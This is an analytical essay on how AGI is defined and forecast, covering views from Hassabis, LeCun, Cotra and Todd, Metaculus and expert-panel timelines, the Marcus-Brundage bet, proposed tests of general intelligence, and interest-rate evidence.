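**Demis Hassabis** says AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities that people have. In February he said that current systems lacked consistency and long-term planning, and that they couldn't keep learning because developers train models and then release them "kind of frozen" (Observer, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). He also wants AGI to show true creativity, which in science means coming up with the right question as well as answering it.

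The first three requirements are consistent with the standard of an individual person, because almost everyone can learn on the job and plan a move to another city. The creativity requirement is stricter than that standard, because Hassabis says the ability to ask the right question separates great scientists from good ones, so even a good scientist would apparently fail his test. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), by October he thought AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, but DeepMind still had technical limits to overcome.

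At the start of 2026, when some people were calling Claude Opus 4.5 AGI, Ajeya Cotra replied that it didn't meet OpenAI's definition or Wikipedia's, because it couldn't yet do some of the useful cognitive work that people do, such as running a profitable vending machine. She didn't think better prompts or software would be enough to fix this. In her view, AI agents are worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which explains why they can beat experts at one-off tasks yet do worse on long, open-ended projects. This is the accountant's problem again, and it seems to me the strongest reason to deny that the models of early 2026 were AGI.

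**Yann LeCun**, a Turing Award winner who now runs AMI Labs, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he made this argument in a lecture in Paris in September. In Seoul the next month, he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself under all conditions. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) also reports that he accepts language models are good at programming and mathematics, but says most of the real world is much less predictable than language.

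LeCun supports this with a calculation, reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A model might train on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly two megabytes a second by sight, or about 115 terabytes in total. So the child has received more data than the model, nearly all of it about the physical world. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one second of vision is usually almost the same as the next. Children born blind also develop general intelligence without this visual data, though they still learn about the world through touch and hearing.

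LeCun proposes systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world while ignoring unpredictable details. If someone balances a pencil on a fingertip and lets go, such a system would predict that the pencil will fall but wouldn't try to predict the direction (Kurir's *Pametniji od pacova*). AMI Labs has raised more than a billion dollars to develop this approach, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome too.

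Hassabis disagrees with LeCun about the route to AGI, though both deny that it is here. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, but that large models trained on broad data would certainly be a key component. Even if LeCun is right that language models will never match people in the physical world, they could already match an individual's breadth in non-physical work.

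### Todd's verdict on four definitions

When GPT-5.4 was among the newest models, Benjamin Todd tested AI against four prominent definitions of AGI and concluded that it met none of them.

| Definition | What it requires | Todd's reason for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's "competent" level | Match the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | AI was worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, and at learning from long experience |
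| *A Definition of AGI* | Match people on ten cognitive abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%, and he doubted that GPT-5.4 would reach 100% on all ten |
| Geoffrey Hinton's | Be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI still did badly at visual navigation and at dealing with people who were trying to cheat it |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Employers wouldn't prefer an AI to a person for almost any job |

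The last verdict depends on reading the charter strictly, as if it required AI to do almost every job, when it refers to "most" valuable work. But the results on freelance projects suggest that AI in mid-2026 also failed to meet the looser standard. Some of Todd's examples, such as trouble with simple web pages, are probably out of date because Astra is much better at operating a computer. His doubts about long projects are harder to dismiss, and they could be enough on their own to support two or three of the four verdicts.

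Todd also considers the reply that models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software around them. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models themselves, and that even if they weren't, we wouldn't have AGI until somebody built that software. He also thinks the word matters in practice, because if people believe AGI has already arrived and life has barely changed, they may not take warnings about more capable systems seriously.

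### Who moved the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of adding a new requirement whenever a machine meets the old one. Steven Pinker defends one set of new tests, by Marcus and Davis, as the "more sensitive instruments" that researchers need as they learn more about a phenomenon (Pinker). This is often a good defence. People had good reason to stop using chess as a test of general ability once computers that could do nothing else had beaten the best players. But a critic who chooses tests only after seeing what the latest model gets wrong will always have an objection.

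Sceptics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that recent claims of AGI rely on definitions that have weakened as commercial incentives have grown. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. In his first declaration of AGI in 2026, Jensen Huang used an especially weak definition, an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia, R&D World reports.

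An AI company can gain by announcing that it has achieved AGI or by calling the idea meaningless. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* suggests that companies were dropping the term because language models couldn't get there. Within a few days of each other, OpenAI's president more or less said the company had achieved AGI, and its chief executive more or less called the idea meaningless.

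Motives don't show who is right, so it helps to ask what each side can point to that somebody wrote down beforehand.

| Who | Earlier standard | Can it settle the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Turing's 1950 paper | No, because it asks whether machines can think and sets no threshold for general intelligence |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, based on achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Only partly, because it gives no pass mark |
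| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's 2018 charter | Yes, if people agree how to measure work, but he didn't apply it in his reported remarks |
| Forrester | Its own definition, published 13 months before its verdict | Yes, but only by Forrester's modest standard |
| Gordon Worley | Criteria he would have given in 2018 | No, because he wrote them down in 2026 |
| Marcus | Ten tasks in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage | Yes, for those tasks |

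Forrester deserves some credit for sticking to its definition when Astra met it. But the firm says Astra is weak at collaboration and passed the learning requirement "just barely", since it loses what it learns at the end of a run. Brockman's standard is harder to identify. Earlier in 2026 he said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing AGI was here, but he gave no scale that would let anyone else check the number.

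Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 description of AGI partly supports both sides. It includes the ability to keep learning, so this demand isn't new, and critics of language models can fairly insist on it. But the description doesn't require flawless reliability or great scientific creativity, so Chen and colleagues have a point when they object that people now ask more of AI than of one another.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

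We can tell whether two people disagree about words or facts by asking whether they expect different behaviour from an AI system in any situation. Worley and Cotra mostly expect the same behaviour. Both recognised that the models of early 2026 had trouble learning after training, but Worley thought they were general enough to call AGI and Cotra didn't. She says she wouldn't fight much over the label. The argument about Hawking is similar, because everyone agrees about what he could do but not about whether "cognitive tasks" should include controlling a body.

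A *Science* article from August 2026 proposes that we stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). Dropping these questions would avoid many arguments about words, but employers and workers still have good reason to ask whether AI can replace someone.

Maudlin's disagreement with Chen and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into either group. The two sides could agree about everything a system will ever do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Maudlin thinks that depends on whether the system produces its answers in a way suitably similar to ours. Research into how models work might help settle the disagreement, but a higher test score wouldn't.

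Other disagreements are about facts. LeCun and Hassabis expect different things from language models, and one of them will turn out to be wrong. Marcus expects strange errors to persist as long as companies rely mainly on the same methods. Cotra thinks better software around the models won't make up for weak learning and memory. Someone could test this by giving an agent a job for several months and checking whether it improves as a new employee would.

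Cotra has also proposed a milestone that makes the factual disagreement easier to see. AI systems would reach it when they could keep running and copying themselves even if every human died. To do that, they would have to maintain power plants, make chips and operate the robots that do both. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years, and she suspects that many people who say we already have AGI would find that prediction crazy. If she is right about them, some people who say AGI is here expect less from AI over the next decade than she does.

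## When AI will surpass people across domains: what the forecasts say and why they differ

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people across most kinds of work differ by decades. Some people who follow AI closely think it could happen before the end of 2027, while the typical expert on a large panel expects it around 2050. Forecasters differ in which event they are predicting, how fast they expect progress to be, and how much they think AI can already do.

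Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, combines the entries into a median date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys scientists who publish at the main AI conferences. The dates from its 2023 survey appear in *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a digest on a personal website. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*.

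| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes four set tests | Median September 2027; middle half September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "General" AI, which passes harder tests | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
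| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

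The "middle half" runs from the date by which forecasters see a 25% chance to the date by which they see a 75% chance.

### One crowd, two events

The two Metaculus questions show how much the choice of event matters, because about 1,800 people have answered one and 1,900 the other on the same website. The easier question began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, before "weakly general AI" replaced "artificial general intelligence" in the title. In that early wording, a single system has to do four things:

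- pass for a human in conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on questions that need common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to (if a lorry can't pass under a bridge because "it" is too tall, "it" must be the lorry)
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
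- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it is doing in the game, so a developer can't qualify by bundling four separate programs. According to the question, a typical college-educated person could easily do all four tasks.

The harder question only requires tasks that "at least some humans" can complete, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market with the same criteria. The system must reliably pass as human in a two-hour conversation involving text, images and audio, while judges try to expose it. It must also know many academic subjects accurately, program well, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car from instructions.

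In October 2026 the median dates for the two events were three years and two months apart, and the dates by which forecasters saw a 75% chance were about seven years apart. Most of each gap must come from differences between the events, since the forecasters had the same news and probably similar views about AI.

The gap used to be much larger. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the Metaculus medians were 2028 and 2040 in October 2022.

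| Date of forecast | Source | Weakly general AI | Wait from that date | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* | 2028 | Over 5 years | 2040 |
| August 2025 | Metaculus | April 2027 | 20 months | – |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | October 2027 | 2 years | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | *Futures of Intelligence* | February 2028 | 2 years | July 2033 |
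| Mid-2026 | Metaculus | June 2028 | 2 years | – |
| October 2026 | Metaculus | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

Other forecasts don't specify the event they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" but gives no definition. Lee (2026) points this out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about how anyone could score the prediction. Even careful writers use "timelines" for several different things. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists the time until a system has some ability, until it affects the physical world, until people no longer direct AI research, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone who expects the first in 2027 and the last in 2035 could truthfully give either date as their "timeline".

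### Why the easier date moved later while scores rose

Between August 2025 and the middle of 2026, benchmark scores rose quickly, yet the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months further into the future. The passing of time can explain most of this shift, although it looks as if forecasters had become more pessimistic.

In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by 9 January 2026, a 50% chance by 19 April 2027 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. If no system had qualified by January 2026 and forecasters had learned nothing else, their new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance (the 25% assigned to dates already past, plus half of the remaining 75%). That date falls in the second half of 2028. The actual median in February 2026 was February 2028. The median had moved later, but by less than the passing of time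 alone would have moved it, so forecasters had become slightly more optimistic about how soon a system would qualify.

Forecasters might have become much more optimistic if the rising scores had been on the tests in the question. A model can improve greatly at fixing software or proving theorems without anyone testing it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Developers would also have trouble showing that a model's training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. When that market opened, the median Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025.

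By October 2026 the median date had moved earlier by nine months. Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra had learned to play the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which is close to what the Atari condition tests. But the harder question has no Atari condition, and its date had moved earlier by more than two and a half years since February. Forecasters must therefore have changed their minds about progress more generally.

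### What the expert panel's date of 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available and meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post describes the event differently, as outperforming the best people on the vast majority of non-physical work.)

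It is easy to read the panel's median of 2050 as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but it applies only if the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%

The experts' other dates can be converted in the same way. A conditional 25% by 2039 becomes 20% overall, and 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when simple interpolation puts the conditional chance at 62.5%. These figures are approximate because each number is the panel's median, and the expert who gave the median probability may not have given the median date.

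The panelists also estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so a system could meet both conditions years before enough of them accepted it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, describes a related problem in an earlier survey. The institute had asked what share of panelists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030, then presented the average answer as a probability. But someone who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid progress" doesn't think rapid progress has a 23% chance. The 2026 question avoids this mistake by asking for a probability directly.

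### Why the slowest ability decides the date

The panel's definition covers *every* non-physical occupation, so AI that surpasses professionals in all of them except psychotherapy doesn't meet it. In general, if AGI requires several abilities, it arrives only when AI has acquired the last of them.

Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and each has an 80% chance of reaching human level by a given year. If either all of them reach it or none do, the chance that all ten do is 80%. If the abilities are independent, the chance is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A forecaster can therefore be optimistic about every ability and still think AGI is unlikely by that year.

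| What the definition requires | Chance if the abilities are independent | Chance if they move together |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities | 11% | 80% |
| At least nine | 38% | 80% |
| At least eight | 68% | 80% |

If the chances of AI gaining each of ten abilities were independent, each would have to be about 98% for the chance of gaining all ten to reach 80%. If each were 80%, the chance of gaining all ten would be about 11%, and the chance of gaining at least nine would be about 38%. Whether a definition requires "all" or "almost all" abilities can therefore matter more than a forecaster's view of any single ability.

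Real abilities fall between these extremes. They depend on the same chips, money and training methods, so progress in one often comes with progress in the others. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research goes well, giving each ability a 95% chance, and a 25% chance that it stalls, giving each a 35% chance. Each ability still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 45%.

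Some abilities may need their own breakthroughs, and Hassabis and Cotra suspect that learning on the job is one of them. If AGI requires ten abilities, and nine arrive in 2028 but lasting memory arrives in 2036, AGI arrives in 2036. By then AI would have had eight more years to improve at the other nine, so the first AGI would probably be far above human level at most things. This may be one reason Metaculus forecasters' median estimate of the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence is only 28 months, although the middle half of their range runs from eight months to almost ten years.

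Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on whether one ability can speed up the development of others. AI that did all of AI research might quickly find ways to supply whatever abilities were still missing, and people who expect this tend to think AGI will follow soon after automated research. Others put AGI much later because they expect the missing abilities to require years of practice in real workplaces, or new factories and robots.

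### How fast people expect progress to be

Differences between the events being forecast can't explain all of the spread in dates. The event in AI Impacts' survey is harder to reach than the panel's because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel's event allows them to cost five times as much. Yet the scientists surveyed gave the harder event a 50% chance by 2047, about ten years earlier than the panel's date for the same overall chance. The scientists must have expected faster progress or answered differently because of how the researchers worded the question.

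Professional forecasters also seem to have changed their minds. In October 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 21% chance that he would by 2050. The 2026 panel's superforecasters were asked about a different event. They gave it an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. The difference between the events probably doesn't fully explain why this is about twice the earlier figure for 2050.

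The AI Futures Project shows how much a date can depend on the method even when the event is fixed. Its Superhuman AI Researcher would make a company prefer firing all its human researchers to having the world's best ones without AI. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends to estimate when it would arrive:

- AI's growing skill at choosing which research to pursue gives July or September 2027.
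- The changing share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028.
- A model in which better AI accelerates the research that produces the next AI gives February 2027.

The first and last results differ by only a few months because, by their estimates, the skill is already near the required level. For an event further away, a feedback loop would have more time to compound, and the difference could be years.

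The group used to rely more on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explained that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon a system would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as computing and algorithms improve, and the forecast date depends heavily on the answer.

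Expected progress also depends on politics. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they call for a pause. The Metaculus and panel forecasts don't make this assumption. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening in 2027 without a slowdown and no chance with one. If they put the chance of a slowdown at 30%, their overall forecast is 42%. A colleague with the same views who assumes no slowdown would report 60%.

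### How much AI is already doing

Forecasters can agree about the event and the rate of progress but choose different starting points. The AI Futures Project changed its starting point after METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is consistent with 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.74).

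Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at less than 4%. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027. Most of this change came from a new estimate of what AI was already doing.

That estimate is uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If AI caused 80% of the change in each case, AI alone would have multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, November would look much less surprising, and the argument for moving the forecast by so much would be much weaker.

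thezvi thinks the shift was in the right direction but that people should have made much of it months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. On this view, the METR report mainly persuaded people to believe what the companies had been saying. The companies had an interest in saying it, so waiting for METR was reasonable, but METR's figure is also a judgement and not a direct measurement. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down.

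Metaculus forecasters have a similar disagreement about the present. In late October 2026, their median date for weakly general AI was September 2027, but they also gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, about a month earlier. A past date can be correct because the question resolves to the date on which developers first described a qualifying system, even if people recognise it later. Some forecasters may have left old entries in place, but the 25% figure also suggests that a good many thought a system such as Astra might already qualify.

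### Benchmark forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
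| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Panel's experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026, before the survey closed |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

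Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow. Mathematicians may take years to validate the solution, but even if it fails, Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

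Todd blames some of his errors on a choice between two trends. Progress sped up in 2024, and he placed many forecasts halfway between the old and new rates, but the new rate continued. He also failed to think in ratios. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, the next comparable step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. (This can't continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%.)

This record is a good reason to expect AI to pass the next benchmark sooner than the median forecaster predicts. But the misses are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because the same fast trend caused most of them. If progress slows in 2027, forecasts based on the last 18 months could all be too early.

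The forecasting record also doesn't justify moving every AGI date earlier by the same amount. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so a forecaster can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about the economy. AGI by a work-based definition depends on both, and on abilities that tests don't measure well.

### Predictions of AGI that failed

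People have also long made forecasts that proved too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five prominent predictions by September, and only one had come true, an IMO gold medal for AI by 2025. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about how accurate careful forecasters are. But the one success was about a test with a marking scheme, and all four misses were about AI replacing or surpassing people at real work.

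Metaculus's median forecast for weakly general AI was once October 2025, a date that also passed too early. That alone doesn't make the forecast a mistake, because even a good forecaster should see half of events arrive after the median date. We would need results from many separate questions to tell whether Metaculus dates are systematically early, and the arrival of the first AGI will give us only one.

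Large revisions to a forecast suggest that it is uncertain. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* gives Lifland's median for AGI as 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. By April 2026 he was moving towards earlier dates again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. He gave reasons for each change, as forecasters should. But anyone who had planned around the 2035 date would have had to start again within a year, so a forecast's range deserves more attention than its median.

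A failed early prediction is weak evidence against a later one. Musk's missed prediction counts against confident claims that AGI is a few months away, especially from people who profit from them, but it barely affects a forecast of a 20% chance by 2039. Similarly, a forecast of 2050 isn't proven right just because AGI didn't arrive in 2026.

One prominent prediction, due soon, is Anthropic's that what it calls powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance under a more precise definition, but credited the company for making a prediction at all. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 instead, Anthropic will have been wrong by about a year, but much closer than the expert panel's median.

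## What evidence would settle the question

We need a way to recognise AGI before we can tell whether a forecast of it has come true. On 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society compared the model's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence, from Turing's onwards.

The comparison includes Astra's scores on seven benchmarks, such as 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Only one of the seven, ARC-AGI-3, is also among the proposed tests of general intelligence that the AGI Society describes. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the comparison lists "Prior GPT evidence" instead of a result for Astra. For the Turing test, that evidence could include the experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.

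Many of the proposals have no pass mark, so a count of passes and failures would mean little. For example, METR's time horizon is a length of time, and DeepMind's levels come without a set of tasks. It is more useful to ask whether a system could pass each test without being general, and whether a general system could fail it.

| Test | What a system has to do | How it could pass without being general | How a general system could fail |
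|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | By copying a chatty manner | By admitting that it is a machine |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | By being too complicated for anyone to trace | By having designers who understand it well |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | By practising in thousands of kitchens | By having no robot body |
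| Robot student test | Take university courses and earn a degree | By already knowing the material | By being unable to do laboratory work |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | By combining thousands of specialised programs | By being unable to do physical jobs |

Nilsson's test is the hardest of these for a narrow system to pass, but also the most expensive to run. Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

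Unannounced tasks make it harder for a system to pass by practising for a particular test. In the Turing-AGI Test, described in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a judge can design any task and doesn't reveal it in advance to the AI or to the person it competes with. A narrow system could still pass if the judge chose unimaginative tasks, and two judges could reach different verdicts on the same system.

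### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

People can also agree on the tasks years in advance. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 (*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*). Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

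A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide. They will consider whether AI could do each task with modest resources, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so that AI doesn't lose just because nobody tried. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but they can't enter ten completely separate systems. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

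| Task | Level | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Probably close |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | The strongest case for a pass |
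| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Mixed evidence |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Reliability in doubt |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books | Best people | No accepted success |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | Best people | No accepted success |
| Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries | Best people | Strong results in mathematics, but no accepted success |
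| Convert written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Best people | Probably close |

The last column is a rough judgement, since the panel doesn't have to rule until the bet ends. According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when OpenAI released Astra that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. A few days later, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he said Astra met only one or two of his ten points. The video-game task is the most likely to be one of them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Astra can finish the puzzle game *Portal* in a few hours. But *Portal* came out in 2007, and Astra may have read complete solutions to it in training. The ARC-AGI-3 games were new to Astra but much simpler than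 most commercial games, so neither result fully meets the condition.

*Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reports that OpenAI gave Astra a set of open mathematics problems and it solved ten. The solutions came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the post, the proofs may still not establish what their titles claim, since a computer can verify a proof even if the theorem is stated wrongly. The bet sets a different test, in which judges would pick 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and the AI would have to convert the proofs in all 20.

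A research head at Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, said Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does", Live Science reports. His praise appeared in OpenAI's own announcement. But on the GDPx test in November, every model scored zero in law.

The creative tasks will be hard to judge, because people can disagree about whether AI has met even a low standard. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster considers whether AI can turn a one-paragraph prompt into a simple story game as good as the worst ones people buy. Two AI models judged that this had probably already happened. The forecaster suspected that people had done more of the work than the criteria allowed, but thought AI could probably meet the criteria with a good harness.

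Requiring eight of the ten tasks makes the bet demanding. A system that did all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need to do two of the four that challenge even the best people alive. Almost everyone would fail, though we call people generally intelligent. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and a reader made a similar point in a comment on the original bet. This is a good objection to using the list as a definition of AGI, as some people did after Astra's release. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a way to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, but few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-quality screenplay. The objection doesn't affect the bet, because Marcus and Brundage said only that success on eight tasks would be evidence *for* generality, not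 that a lower score would show its absence.

A system could also pass while lacking an important ability. None of the ten tasks requires remembering a client from one month to the next, so a system with no lasting memory might do eight of them. At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That is a small group compared with the about 1,800 people who have forecast weakly general AI on the same website.

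### Profits, expert panels and interest rates

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI for their contract. In March, Jacobs (2026) wrote in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that performance targets and risk clauses at companies such as these depended on whether AGI had been "achieved". The two companies reportedly first defined AGI as systems capable of reaching $100 billion in profits. Their revised agreement of October 2025 instead required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In September 2026, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

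Profits are a poor measure of generality, even though accountants can measure them. A system that only sold advertising could earn $100 billion if it did that well enough, while a fully general system could earn far less if several companies had one and competed on price. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could make the industry resemble the taxi apps Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple.

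A panel could avoid both errors by examining what the system can do, but its members would still need to agree on what AGI is. The panel could have settled what the companies owed each other because they had agreed to accept its verdict, but nobody else had agreed to do so.

Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect fast growth want to borrow and invest. Both push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates, so if investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%.

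Real interest rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of the rise to technology companies' spending on AI. But he also cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term yields on US government debt fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. He thinks this suggests that the releases disappointed investors.

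Interest rates are useful evidence of how investors expect AI to affect the economy, but weak evidence of what an AI system can do today. Rates can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as heavy government borrowing. They could also stay low after AGI arrived, if investors hadn't recognised it or expected companies to adopt it slowly.

### An AI population that could survive without people

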